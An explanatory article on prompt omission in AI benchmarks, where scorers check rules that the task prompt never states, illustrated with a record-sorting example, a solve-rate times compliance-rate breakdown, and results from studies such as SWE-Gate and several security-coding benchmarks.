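# Prompt omission in AI benchmarks: scoring a model on rules it was never told

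## What a model is told and what a scorer checks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for scoring an AI model's output on them. Developers use the scores to compare models and track progress, and readers usually take a higher score to mean a more capable model. Prompt omission is a defect in which the scoring procedure enforces a rule that appears nowhere in the model's instructions. A model can then follow its instructions, still fail, and get the same score as if it had been unable to do the work.

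### The parts of a benchmark

A task's specification is everything the model is told about the task. For a quiz question, this may be a single sentence. For an agent (a model that runs commands and edits files over many steps), it also includes the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the task, and any files the agent receives as instructions. The harness is the software that delivers the specification, runs the model and passes the output to the scorer. The scorer turns that output into a score by applying checks, each a condition the output must meet. In the simplest case, a task passes only if every check holds, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks passed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses nearly the same division but calls the scorer a "grader".

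The score depends on all of these parts, even the ones that seem minor. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one small model on a set of school mathematics problems and changed only the harness's limit on response length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (the word fragments in which models write) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

Three kinds of scorer are common. An exact-match scorer compares the model's answer with a stored one, sometimes after tidying up spaces or capitals. It takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but it rejects correct answers that are written differently. Unit tests are short programs that run the model's code and check how it behaves, and benchmarks generally hide them from the model. In SWE-bench, a widely used collection of software repair tasks, the model receives a code repository and a description of a problem,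 and the hidden tests come from the change that originally fixed it. Aggarwal and Hu point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) that most of those tests were meant to confirm that one fix worked, not to accept every fix that works. For essays, research reports and conversations, a second language model often decides which criteria the output meets from a written list, called a rubric. Any of these scorers can contain a rule missing from the specification, as a stored string, a line of test code or an item in a rubric.

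### Sorting the records

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the prompt's instruction is "sort the records", but the test accepts only one descending order, which depends on a field absent from the prompt. As an invented illustration, suppose there are four records, each with an amount and a date: A (70, March), B (90, January), C (90, June) and D (55, April). Assume that the records should be sorted by amount. The test requires the largest amount first and, where two amounts are equal, the later date first.

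| How the reader sorts | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest amount first | D, A, B, C | Fail |
| Largest first, equal amounts left in their original order | B, C, A, D | Fail |
| Largest first, equal amounts by later date | C, B, A, D | Pass |

All three readers are competent, and all three lists are sorted. The second reader handled equal items the way Python's built-in sorting function does, and failed because of the position of one pair. Someone who had asked a colleague for this list would probably accept any of the three, or ask for the other direction and get it a minute later. The test doesn't allow a follow-up request, and it fails the first two lists just as it would fail an unsorted one.

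A model can do the job here without meeting the further condition. The benchmark *SWE-Gate* (2026) is designed to separate the two. Each task comes with two reference repairs that both fix the bug, but only one also satisfies an additional engineering constraint, which has its own test. The sorting test combines the two results into one score, so a reader cannot recover them separately.

### When a check counts as unstated

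An unstated check tests for something the specification neither states nor implies. Implied requirements don't count as unstated because no specification spells out everything. For example, if the specification doesn't give the order for a list, but every other list in the program runs from largest to smallest, a careful reader would infer that this one should too.

Aggarwal and Hu offer a practical way to judge whether a software test is overspecified. They ask whether it would pass every correct fix written by competent developers who work in the repository and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. On their four-point scale, a test that requires a standard type of error, or an existing pattern in the code, still counts as reasonably specified. A test that requires one order among several valid ones is overspecified, and the sorting test falls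 in that category. Auditors still have to judge what competent developers would plausibly do, and two auditors can disagree.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, supply a notation that shows where the gap comes from. Let T be the behaviour that the tests check, P the behaviour that the prompt requires (outright or by implication), and G everything that the benchmark's own reference solution does. In a well-formed task,

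T ⊆ P ⊆ G.

The tests should check only what the prompt requires, and the reference solution should do everything the prompt requires, along with some incidental things. Prompt omission occurs when the tests check something the prompt doesn't require. In the sorting task, whoever wrote the reference solution had to put the two equal records in some order and did so by date. Someone then built the test from that solution's output, so the test also required date order, but nobody added the rule to the prompt.

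Yao and colleagues mostly study the opposite gap, the part of P that lies outside T, where the prompt requires something the tests don't check. This gap inflates scores. Of 4,487 agent submissions that had passed their benchmarks' tests, an automated audit by Yao and colleagues rejected 1,545 (34.4%) for violating a task requirement. A benchmark can have both gaps, so fixing its prompt omissions does not by itself make its scores accurate.

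Yao and colleagues also describe a case on the border between implied and unstated. A prompt called for a program that writes its output to a file when the user types a format name, a colon and a file path, but it did not specify how to handle paths that contain a colon. The reference solution handled them, but many submissions did not. Yao and colleagues considered this a defect in the prompt and proposed adding a line telling the model to split at the first colon only. No official test covered the case, so no submission lost points for it, but a test written from the reference solution could easily have checked for this unstated requirement.

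In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited CooperBench, a benchmark in which pairs of agents add features to shared code. They worked from the principle that a benchmark may hide its test cases but should publish its requirements. If a task asks for software that reads JSON, a common data format, it is fair to test that software on a JSON file the model has never seen. But one CooperBench task asked for support for JSON and CSV, and its scorer also required YAML, a third format. Another asked for error handling, and its scorer required the exact words "Editing failed". By the same principle, the sorting benchmark can keep its records secret but should publish the tie-break.

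The gap is always between the specification and the scorer, and people attribute it to whichever one they would rather fix. Wang and colleagues found major faults of some kind in about a quarter of the tasks they audited. They class the sorting example as a fault in the instruction, but they class a test that rejects correct program output for lacking a final line break as a fault in the evaluation. If the prompt didn't mention the line break, the two cases have the same structure, and either can be fixed by stating the rule or by no longer enforcing it.

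### Why the omission is a confound

When a prompt omits a rule that the scorer checks, the score depends on both the model's ability and whether its habits happen to match the benchmark author's. These causes are confounded, so people who read the score as a measure of ability cannot tell from it alone which one produced the result. Suppose one model always sorts dates earliest first and another always sorts them latest first. On ten tasks where the scorer checks for latest first but the prompt omits that rule, the first model scores zero and the second scores ten, though both sort perfectly well. Adding a hundred more such tasks would not help, because the same mismatch recurs each time, creating a bias that averaging cannot remove as it would random noise.

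The bias can even favour the model that pays less attention to its instructions. Anthropic's engineers recount that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found tasks in its own benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grading required them to exceed it. Models that aimed for the stated target lost points to models that ignored it. (Anthropic names its own Claude among the losers, so it has an interest in the story.)

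The pattern of scores sometimes reveals the confound. During training, the language model Mellum2 scored near zero on the question-answering parts of RULER, a test of how well models handle very long texts, but scored normally on other parts. This led its developers to look for a cause, which a middling score such as 40% might not have done. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the model was following the question with more questions of the same sort, and an exact-match scorer marked all of these responses wrong. The report attributes the near-zero scores to the formatting of the prompt rather than a lack of ability.

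Anthropic's engineers report that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results, and 95% after a round of fixes. The fixes addressed ambiguous task descriptions, but also grading errors, such as rejecting "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…". The team also moved the model to a less restrictive harness. It is therefore impossible to tell from the two scores alone how many of the 53 points came from rules missing from the prompt.

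To find out whether a missing rule caused a failure, the experimenter has to add the rule to the prompt and change nothing else. For the sorting task, the experimenter adds one sentence ("put the largest amount first and, where amounts are equal, the later date first") and runs the task again with the same model, harness and scorer. A model's results vary between attempts, so both versions of the prompt need several attempts. If the model now passes reliably where it had reliably failed, the missing sentence caused the failures. If it still fails, the omission may still be a flaw in the benchmark, but it does not explain this model's score.

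### Four things that resemble prompt omission

Models can be sensitive to wording even when the prompt includes the rule. A model may do better, for example, when the full sorting rule is written as a sentence than when it is written as a bulleted list, or the reverse. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a problem with the prompt in a benchmark called CyberMetric, which showed the required answer format using a template with a literal placeholder. Four of ten models failed to answer properly because of the placeholder: two returned mostly empty outputs, one copied it out, and one continued the instructions. All four gave valid responses once the auditors removed it. The original prompt already included the required format, so the fix was to present the same information more clearly.

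A prompt can also raise scores by drawing out better reasoning. For example, adding "think step by step" to the sorting prompt might stop a model from dropping a record from a list of five hundred, but it doesn't tell the model how to handle ties. If the score rises after this addition, the model can do better work under the same rules, whereas a rise after adding the tie-break sentence shows that the model had lacked a rule.

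Wrong answer keys also cause unfair failures, and fixing these requires correcting the key rather than adding rules to the prompt. If the stored answer to the sorting task listed A, with 70, ahead of B, with 90, a model that followed the complete rule would still fail. Such errors are common enough to matter for scores near the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 re-examination of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which found errors of some kind in 6.49% of the questions.

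In the last case, the scorer misgrades an answer that follows every instruction in the prompt. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and asked them to finish with the line "The answer is" followed by a letter. Their scorer ignored that line and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. A model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong was graded on the last option in its explanation. On one set of questions, this created a spurious gap of 29.8 percentage points between models. Verma found that identical outputs could score anywhere from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending on the code that extracted the answer. The scorer needs fixing in this case, because the model was told the rule and followed it.

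Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found that their scorer mishandled Greek numbers, which use a full stop to separate thousands. It read a correct "114.200" as 114.2. The error affected only five of 1,100 mathematics answers. It could be called a misreading, since the models wrote numbers the way Greek readers do. But an instruction to leave out the separators would have prevented it, so by that test it is also a prompt omission.

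## How an unstated check changes a score

When tasks contain an unstated check, the share of outputs that pass is the product of two rates:

joint pass rate = solve rate × compliance rate.

The solve rate is the share of all tasks on which the model produces a working output. The compliance rate is the share of those working outputs that also meet the unstated check. Multiplying the two gives the joint pass rate, which is the share of all tasks on which the output both works and meets the check. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and produces 80 working outputs, 40 of which meet the check. Its solve rate is 80%, its compliance rate is 50% and its joint pass rate is 40%. The formula holds whether or not the two rates are related, because the number of working outputs cancels out: 80/100 × 40/80 = 40/100.

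Leaving a rule out of the prompt mainly affects the compliance rate, the share of solved tasks whose solutions also meet the rule. The model should be able to do about as much of the work, because the job description is unchanged, but nothing in the prompt steers it toward the version that the scorer accepts. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks and half of those solutions meet the unstated check. A benchmark that gives each task a single pass or fail publishes only the resulting 40%. A model that solved just 40 tasks and met the check on all of them would get the same score, though it can do only half as much of the work.

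*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) compared test results with design-rule compliance on 495 software repair tasks, using rules drawn from the projects' old code reviews. Across seven combinations of agent and model, whether a repair passed its tests gave almost no information about whether it followed the rules. The highest association was 0.12 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Three language models judged compliance by majority vote, and human experts agreed with them about 81% of the time, so judging errors may have hidden a weak association.

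### The same repairs with and without the rule

*SWE-Gate* measures both rates directly, on 303 repair tasks in 75 open-source Python projects. Its developers collected rules from real code reviews in which a maintainer had asked for a change before accepting the code. For each rule, they found a place in another project where it would naturally apply and planted a bug there. They then wrote functional tests for the bug and separate constraint tests for the rule. Language models did much of this work, and people inspected every task that passed the automatic screening.

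In one task, a function exports tables to the file format of Stata, a statistics program. The planted bug makes the function silently accept data types the format doesn't support. The functional test passes if the function raises an error for these types, but the constraint test also requires the error message to name the unsupported type. A developer who had only the bug report might well include the name, but the report doesn't include this requirement.

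Four models attempted every task both with the bug report alone and with the rule added in plain language. The projects, harness, hidden tests and 100-step limit stayed the same. The table gives each rate in percent, first without the rule and then with it.

| Model | Solve rate | Compliance rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 → 74.9 | 54.6 → 70.5 | 41.3 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 → 66.7 | 54.2 → 64.4 | 38.0 → 42.9 |
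| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6 → 61.7 | 50.7 → 64.2 | 36.3 → 39.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 → 9.2 | 20.8 → 46.4 | 3.3 → 4.3 |

GPT-5.5 scores 41.3% when the rules are left out of the prompt (a solve rate of 0.756 × a compliance rate of 0.546) and 52.8% when they are included (0.749 × 0.705). The gain of 11.5 points comes entirely from higher compliance, since the solve rate fell slightly.

The omission also distorted the comparison between models. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 3.3 points when the prompt left out the rule and by 9.9 points when it included the rule. Without the rule, the two models complied at almost the same rate, so GPT-5.5's small lead came almost entirely from its higher solve rate. When given the rule, GPT-5.5 made better use of it. Scores from prompts without the rule don't show this difference, which matters to anyone choosing a model for a project with written rules.

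Stating the rule also lowered every model's solve rate, by 0.7 points for GPT-5.5 and by as much as 9.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini. *SWE-Gate* suggests that an extra requirement makes the repair more complicated and may steer the agent away from a simpler patch that works. The drop cancelled most of the benefit of GPT-5.4-mini's improved compliance. Had its solve rate stayed the same, its joint pass rate would have been about 46% instead of 39.6%.

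Two experiments on secure programming suggest that the effect of an unstated check on a score varies a good deal. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave models 450 programming tasks whose specifications deliberately never mentioned security, then ran hidden tests for both function and security. It then reran four models with one added sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of tasks on which GPT-5.6-Sol passed both kinds of test rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share on which its code worked, secure or not, fell by only 1.5 points. Dividing the first share by the second shows that about 28% of its working solutions were secure without the added sentence and about 53% with it. Two other models gained 15.6 and 16.9 points on the joint pass rate with no loss of working code, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1.

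*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result. When the prompt included security requirements, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of programs that both worked and resisted rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. If both percentages refer to the same 28 cases, the number of working programs must have dropped from about 26 to about 21. When an agent wrote the code, compliance with the requirements also rose, but the number of programs that both worked and resisted fell slightly, from 16 to 15 in one set of tasks and from 18 to 16 in another. With samples this small, the changes in that number could easily be due to chance. Still, the results show how a large improvement in compliance can barely change the published score.

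Chance could also affect the *SWE-Gate* results, because each model attempted each task only once per condition. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench tasks and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to make output as repeatable as possible. Given that variation, GPT-5.5's gain of 11.5 points is very unlikely to be noise, but GPT-4o-mini's gain of 1.0 point and GPT-5.5's loss of 0.7 points in solve rate could be.

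Whether GPT-5.5's lead widened is harder to judge, because the change depends on four separate runs. If each score had an independent standard deviation of 1.5 points, the change in the lead would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. The observed change was 6.6 points, which suggests the lead did widen, but the runs need to be repeated.

### Violations that remain when the rule is known

GPT-5.5 broke the rule in 45.4% of its working repairs when the prompt omitted it, and in 29.5% when the prompt stated it. The difference of 15.9 points is about a third of the original violations. On the simplest reading, the omission caused that third, and GPT-5.5 would have broken the rule in the other two thirds even if the prompt had stated it. So not every failure on an unstated check should be blamed on the prompt.

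The estimate is rough because the two groups of working repairs don't cover exactly the same tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 229 tasks in one condition and 227 in the other, but it probably solved some only with the rule and others only without it. Results can differ even when nothing has changed. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature 0.

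For GPT-5.5, the totals are close enough that the estimate is probably reasonable, but it can mislead when they differ more, as they do for GPT-4o-mini. That model's working repairs fell from 48 to 28, while the number that also met the rule rose only from 10 to 13. Its compliance rate rose from 20.8% to 46.4%, the largest apparent benefit in the table, mostly because there were fewer working repairs to divide by. If stating a rule makes a model fail at tasks where it would otherwise have broken the rule, the compliance rate rises even when the number of compliant repairs stays the same.

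A model might break a rule it has been given for several reasons. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of coding agents and the constraints placed on them, includes categories for agents that misunderstand a rule, agents that break it to get the code working, agents that try to follow it but lack the skill, and agents that follow it in the main case but miss an edge case.

*SWE-Gate*'s results by type of rule suggest that such partial compliance is common. Among GPT-5.5's working repairs, 82% complied when the rule required distinguishing a missing value from an empty one, and 63% complied when it required extending the repair beyond the case in the bug report. GPT-5.4-mini's rates were further apart, at 74% and 46%. A narrow repair can fix the reported bug without satisfying a rule that covers all similar cases.

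A model may still break the rules after it is told them and given a second attempt. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, agents received the relevant design rules after finishing a repair and could then revise it. The share of repairs that broke at least one applicable rule fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model except GPT-5 also passed fewer functional tests after revising.

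The sentence that Wu and colleagues added asked for secure code in general but did not say which data a program should withhold or which network addresses it should refuse to contact. Performance on those two kinds of task stayed close to zero, so some of the failures that remained after the reminder may be due to missing information. *SWE-Gate* supplies the particular rule for each task, which makes its remaining violations easier to interpret.

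### Where compliance comes from when nobody states the rule

GPT-5.5 followed the rule in more than half of its working repairs, even though it hadn't been told to. A model can follow an unstated rule because of common convention, clues in the environment, luck, or memory of the benchmark from training.

A model can pass an unstated check by following convention. Some unstated rules describe what competent people in a field do anyway, and a model that has learned the field's habits will follow them unprompted. In the main run by Wu and colleagues, which had no security reminder, six models produced working and secure code on 34.3% of attempts when the risk was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a list. Programmers learn to prevent memory errors as part of writing code properly. When the risk was revealing private information, the rate was 0.7%, or one success in 144 attempts.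 Which information is private depends on who will use the program, and no general convention determines it.

An agent can also infer a missing rule from its environment, for example by sorting a list the way the rest of the program does, but these clues can mislead it too. Wu and colleagues found that models wrote secure code at least as often when rebuilding a whole section of a project as when filling a gap in an existing function. They suggest that the code around the gap makes the agent more likely to reproduce the original flaw. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a similar effect in projects with written rules, where agents sometimes copy common patterns from nearby code instead of following the documented guidance.

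Luck matters most when the check accepts only one of several equally good options. The sorting task from the previous section left two two-way choices open, so a model that picked at random would pass a quarter of the time. With five such choices, it would pass 1 time in 32, however well it sorted.

Finally, a model may remember the task or its solution from training and reproduce details that the prompt never mentioned. This is a particular worry for coding benchmarks built from public repairs. Security experts who examined 20 failed attempts per model for Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced published code from memory, including its vulnerabilities. This lowered their scores because the security tests rejected the published flaws, but recalling published code could raise a score on a benchmark whose tests came from the published fix. *SWE-Gate* moves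 each rule into a different project, partly to make memorised repairs less useful, though it doesn't claim to rule out the problem.

A model can satisfy a rule it was never told by following conventions, noticing clues, remembering the answer, or being lucky. A benchmark might reasonably measure the first two, but luck isn't a skill and remembering the answer doesn't help on new work. A compliance rate measured with the rules withheld combines all four, and even *SWE-Gate*'s separate tests cannot show how much each contributed to GPT-5.5's 54.6%.

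### Leaving out many requirements at once

*SWE-Gate* withholds one stated constraint from each task. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied prompts that leave out many requirements at once. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three jobs (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). Some came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o suggested the rest when asked to imagine what could go wrong or to find faults in sample outputs, and human annotators chose which to keep. The travel advice list includes mentioning visa requirements, and the product description list includes a minimum length of 500 characters.

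Each test prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements. Yang and colleagues rotated the selection so that each requirement was included as often as it was left out. They checked every output against all 20, using short programs or a language model. A human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of a sample of the language model's verdicts.

The three models in the main comparison (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) often met requirements that the prompt left out. Yang and colleagues counted an omitted requirement as guessed when at least 98% of a model's outputs met it, which happened in 41.1% of cases. This figure is not comparable with *SWE-Gate*'s compliance rates because it counts only requirements that a model almost always meets. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points.

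Models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. They guessed 65.2% of requirements from developers' own prompts. Developers had evidently written down many things the models would have done anyway, and perhaps missed others that they needed to state.

Models also behaved less consistently across updates when a requirement was unstated. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance dropped by more than 20% after an update on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim.

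Changing the rest of the prompt had a similar effect. The success rate on unstated requirements varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than double that for stated ones. A score on a benchmark with unstated checks can therefore fall after a model update or a small edit to the prompt, even if the model can do the job as well as before.

Stating every requirement in the prompt did not reliably solve the problem. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but when there were 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. About 11% of pairs of requirements conflicted. For example, asking for an explanation of code that a beginner could follow worked less well when the prompt also asked for a description of error handling. Yang and colleagues also saw large drops with no obvious conflict, which they attribute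 to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

They then used a program to search for the best subset of requirements to state in prompts that originally listed 19. Llama-3.3-70B's performance across all 20 requirements improved by 3.8% on average, and the prompts became more than 40% shorter.

These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. Yang and colleagues found the same general pattern in two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, and with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. But models guessed only 25.1% of the unstated requirements in those two tasks, so the 41.1% figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks and requirements. A benchmark author who needs to add only one missing tie-break, rather than 19 requirements, can usually do so without overloading the prompt.

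### How two models can change places

An unstated check can shrink or widen the gap between two models' scores, or even reverse their order. Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, attempt the same 100 tasks. For simplicity, assume that stating the rule doesn't change how many tasks either one solves.

| Model | Solve rate | Compliance, rule withheld | Score, rule withheld | Compliance, rule stated | Score, rule stated |
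|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 40% | 90% | 72% |
| B | 60% | 75% | 45% | 90% | 54% |

B leads by five points when the prompt omits the rule. B can do less of the task than A, but its default output passes the check more often. If the prompt states the rule, both models follow it equally well and A leads by 18 points.

Writing S for a model's solve rate and C for its compliance rate, A scores higher than B whenever

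S(A) / S(B) > C(B) / C(A).

A solves tasks at 1.33 times B's rate (80/60). With the rule withheld, B complies at 1.5 times A's rate (75/50), so B scores higher. With the rule stated, they comply at the same rate, so A scores higher. If an omission reduced every model's compliance in the same proportion, the compliance ratio and the ranking would stay the same, although the gaps in points would shrink.

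The model that solves fewer tasks can still score higher when the prompt states the rule. If A complied only 60% of the time after being told the rule, it would score 48% and B would stay ahead with 54%. B's lead would then reflect a real difference in how well the models follow a stated rule, which is useful to anyone choosing between them.

*SWE-Gate* has no ranking reversal in its joint scores. Without the rule, its three stronger models had compliance rates within four points of one another, too close to change the order. On solve rate, however, GPT-5.4-mini led DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 1.6 points with the rule withheld and trailed it by 5.0 points with the rule stated. A benchmark that ran only the functional tests would have ranked the two models differently depending on whether the prompt included a rule that those tests didn't check.

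Wu and colleagues' joint scores do contain a small reversal. Qwen3.8-Max led GLM-5.3 by 0.7 points before the security reminder and trailed it by 0.6 points afterwards. Differences that small can easily reverse by chance. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, reports three runs of eight agents on the same tasks. The top two and the last kept their places, but Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash swapped third and fourth place between runs, even though the prompt was unchanged.

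## How much a short addition to the prompt can change

In *SWE-Gate*, stating the rule raised scores by 1.0 to 11.5 points. In another experiment, adding a few kilobytes of text to the prompt raised a model's pass rate from zero to about two thirds. In a third, telling a model all of its requirements at the start raised its score by one point.

### Conventions that nobody could guess

In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 15 tasks that depend on private conventions, the kind of in-house rule a new employee has to be told. One task is to calculate the cost of a product from its list of parts. The conventions are to add a 12% overhead at every level of assembly, count a missing part price as zero and assign −1.00 where the list refers back to itself. A competent analyst who hadn't been told these rules might well add the overhead only once and get the wrong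 total.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task five times with a short document containing the conventions and five times without it, using byte-identical task instructions. It passed 51 of 75 attempts (68.0%) with the document and none of 75 without it. The instructions mentioned an in-house specification and told the agent to use common conventions if it couldn't find one, so an agent without the document still had reason to submit an answer.

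On the parts task, Tian and colleagues also tried a document of nearly the same length and structure in which three conventions were plausible but wrong, including an overhead of 15%. The model, which had passed all five attempts with the correct document, failed all five with this one. The extra text alone didn't help, at least for this model on this task. On another task, they cut the document from 4,379 bytes to 1,078 by removing the explanations and worked examples, and the model still passed every time.

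The comparison depends on keeping the conventions out of everything else the model sees. Tian and colleagues checked this with a leak audit, which scans the instructions and task files for the private values and any mention of the document. They had audit scripts for nine of the 15 tasks. Such a scan can find a literal "12%" but could miss an old invoice that lets the model work out the rate. However, a leak like that would have helped the model when it lacked the document, and the model never passed without it.

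The zero follows from the design, because Tian and colleagues chose rules that a model could not derive from the task and made the scorer enforce them. Their result shows how large the effect can be, but not how often ordinary benchmarks contain such rules. Some of the documents also supplied code for difficult calculations. A capable agent could in principle have written that code itself, so part of the gain came from help with the work rather than from being told the rules.

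For comparison, the paper cites two benchmarks whose extra material is useful but not essential. On 114 telecom support tasks in τ²-bench, a workflow manual raised GPT-4.1's score from 34.2% to 51.8%. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, background notes raised GPT-4o's score on individual steps from 25.0% to 35.4%.

Even with the conventions document available, Claude Opus 4.8 failed every attempt at three of the 15 tasks, and a second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, passed only 17 of 75 attempts. For two tasks that Qwen had failed every time, Tian and colleagues put the conventions and the data (a reduced set for one task) into a single conversation and asked the model to restate the rules, then do the task. Qwen did both correctly in all 20 conversations. Since it could evidently understand the rules and do the calculations, its earlier failures on these two tasks probably came from trouble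 finding files, using tools or writing the output in the required form.

### The sentence in the long document

The best-known case of a single sentence added to the prompt greatly changing a score dates from 2023. Gregory Kamradt had tested whether Claude 2.1 could find one sentence in a very long text. He used Paul Graham's essays about startups and planted a sentence recommending eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. When asked for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, the model often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer.

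Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, published that December, reports that adding one sentence raised the score from 27% to 98%. The sentence was "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", and Anthropic placed it at the start of the model's answer, so the model had to continue from there. Anthropic was testing its own model and had an interest in the higher score.

This was arguably a missing rule. The scoring required an answer based on the planted sentence, but the question gave no indication that a stray remark about sandwiches should count as evidence. Anthropic had trained the model not to answer from a document that gave too little support, and thought this training had made it less likely to rely on sentences that looked out of place. When asked about a sentence that belonged to one of the essays, the model answered correctly wherever that essay appeared,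 without any change to the prompt.

However, the added words don't state the rule. They commit the model to quoting something, which makes it harder for the model to then decline, so "steering" seems the better description. A paired run to test the effect of the missing rule would have told the model that out-of-place sentences count, without dictating how its answer began. Either way, the original 27% badly understated the model's ability to find the sentence.

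The advice later moved into the prompt itself. *Long context prompting tips* (Willison, 2024) reports that by August 2024, Anthropic's documentation suggested asking Claude to extract relevant quotes before replying. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which now uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples, still has a section on long documents. The prompt can also cause newer tests of long texts to go wrong, as Mellum2's near-zero scores on parts of RULER showed.

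### One sentence about security

*BAXBENCH* (2025) is a more recent example of adding a single sentence to the prompt, this time about something the scorer does check. Its 392 tasks ask for 28 web application backends (the parts that run on a server) in each of 14 programming environments. The scorer runs functional tests and then attacks the finished application with real exploits.

The plain prompt contains no reminder about security. A second version adds a general instruction to "follow security best practices", and a third names the weaknesses that the exploits will target. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reproduces the published scores for Claude Opus 4.5. The middle column below is the last column divided by the first.

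| Prompt | Working code | Secure share of working code | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 65.1% | 56.1% |
| One general sentence | 84.7% | 78.0% | 66.1% |
| Weaknesses named | 80.9% | 84.9% | 68.6% |

Adding the general sentence raised the score by 10.0 points, and naming the weaknesses raised it by only another 2.5. Apparently the model could already avoid many security flaws, but the prompt had to say that security mattered for this job. The detailed list made the working code safer but also reduced the amount of working code, which offset much of the benefit. Even with the weaknesses named, about 15% of the working applications were open to attack.

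The gain also depends on the model, as it did with the similar sentence that Wu and colleagues added to their security benchmark.

A short addition can also appear useless because programs that follow it fail a second unstated check. In the small experiment from the previous section, where detailed security requirements barely raised the joint score, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* attributes much of the shortfall to functional tests that use values the tasks never state. One test registers a user with the password "pass1", which a program written to the security requirements rejected because it required at least eight characters. In that run, the requirements led to six failures on tasks that had passed with the plain prompt, and four of those six programs failed only because they were stricter than the test expected.

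The study's author, Pedro Farinha, then retested programs written by an agent, replacing the short passwords, short application secrets and invalid card numbers in the tests with values that meet published standards. For one web framework, the score with the requirements rose from 16 to 20 out of 28, while the score without them stayed at 17. That three-task difference could be chance. Farinha also chose the new values after seeing the results, and he designed the tool that supplied the requirements. The password example doesn't depend on statistics, though, because the model followed the rule it was given and failed because of another that was left out.

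### Additions that do part of the work

Some additions to a prompt supply more than a rule. *Pixels or Code?* (2026) tested models on editing visual material such as dashboards, where one change often requires others. In one task, the user asks the model to lower a minimum order threshold from $50 to $40. Orders of $43 and $45 are then no longer at risk, so the dashboard's revenue at risk should fall from $126.50 to $38.50 and the number of at-risk orders from three to one.

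Spelling out such linked changes in the prompts for 316 tasks raised the score for making them from 0.551 to 0.868. The visual quality score barely changed, from 4.449 to 4.453, so the added text improved only what it described. But that text also gave the model the new totals, which it would otherwise have had to calculate. A careful reader of the short request would probably have known to update the totals anyway. The gain therefore combines the effect of stating a requirement with the effect of supplying part of the answer. Adding only "update everything that depends on the threshold" would have separated these effects better.

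*SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark for models that control devices, ran the comparison in the other direction by rewriting its instructions in eight styles. OpenAI's Astra scored 36.3 points lower when the instructions left details implicit than when they followed a fixed template, a relative drop of 44.7%, which implies a fall from about 81% to 45%. Its accuracy on individual device settings fell by only 22.8 points, because one missing detail can fail a whole task even when most of the work is right. The rewriting changed the wording as well as the content, so some of the loss may come from the wording rather than the missing details. Across the nine models tested, though, informal instructions that kept the details lowered scores much less.

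Even a sentence with no useful content can change a result. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. After a failed attempt, the experimenters ran the task again, adding either a correction about how to perform it or a neutral sentence that asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. For every publicly released model tested, the neutral sentence turned more failures into successes than the corrections did. Someone who had tried only the corrections might have concluded that the robots failed because they lacked the information in them.

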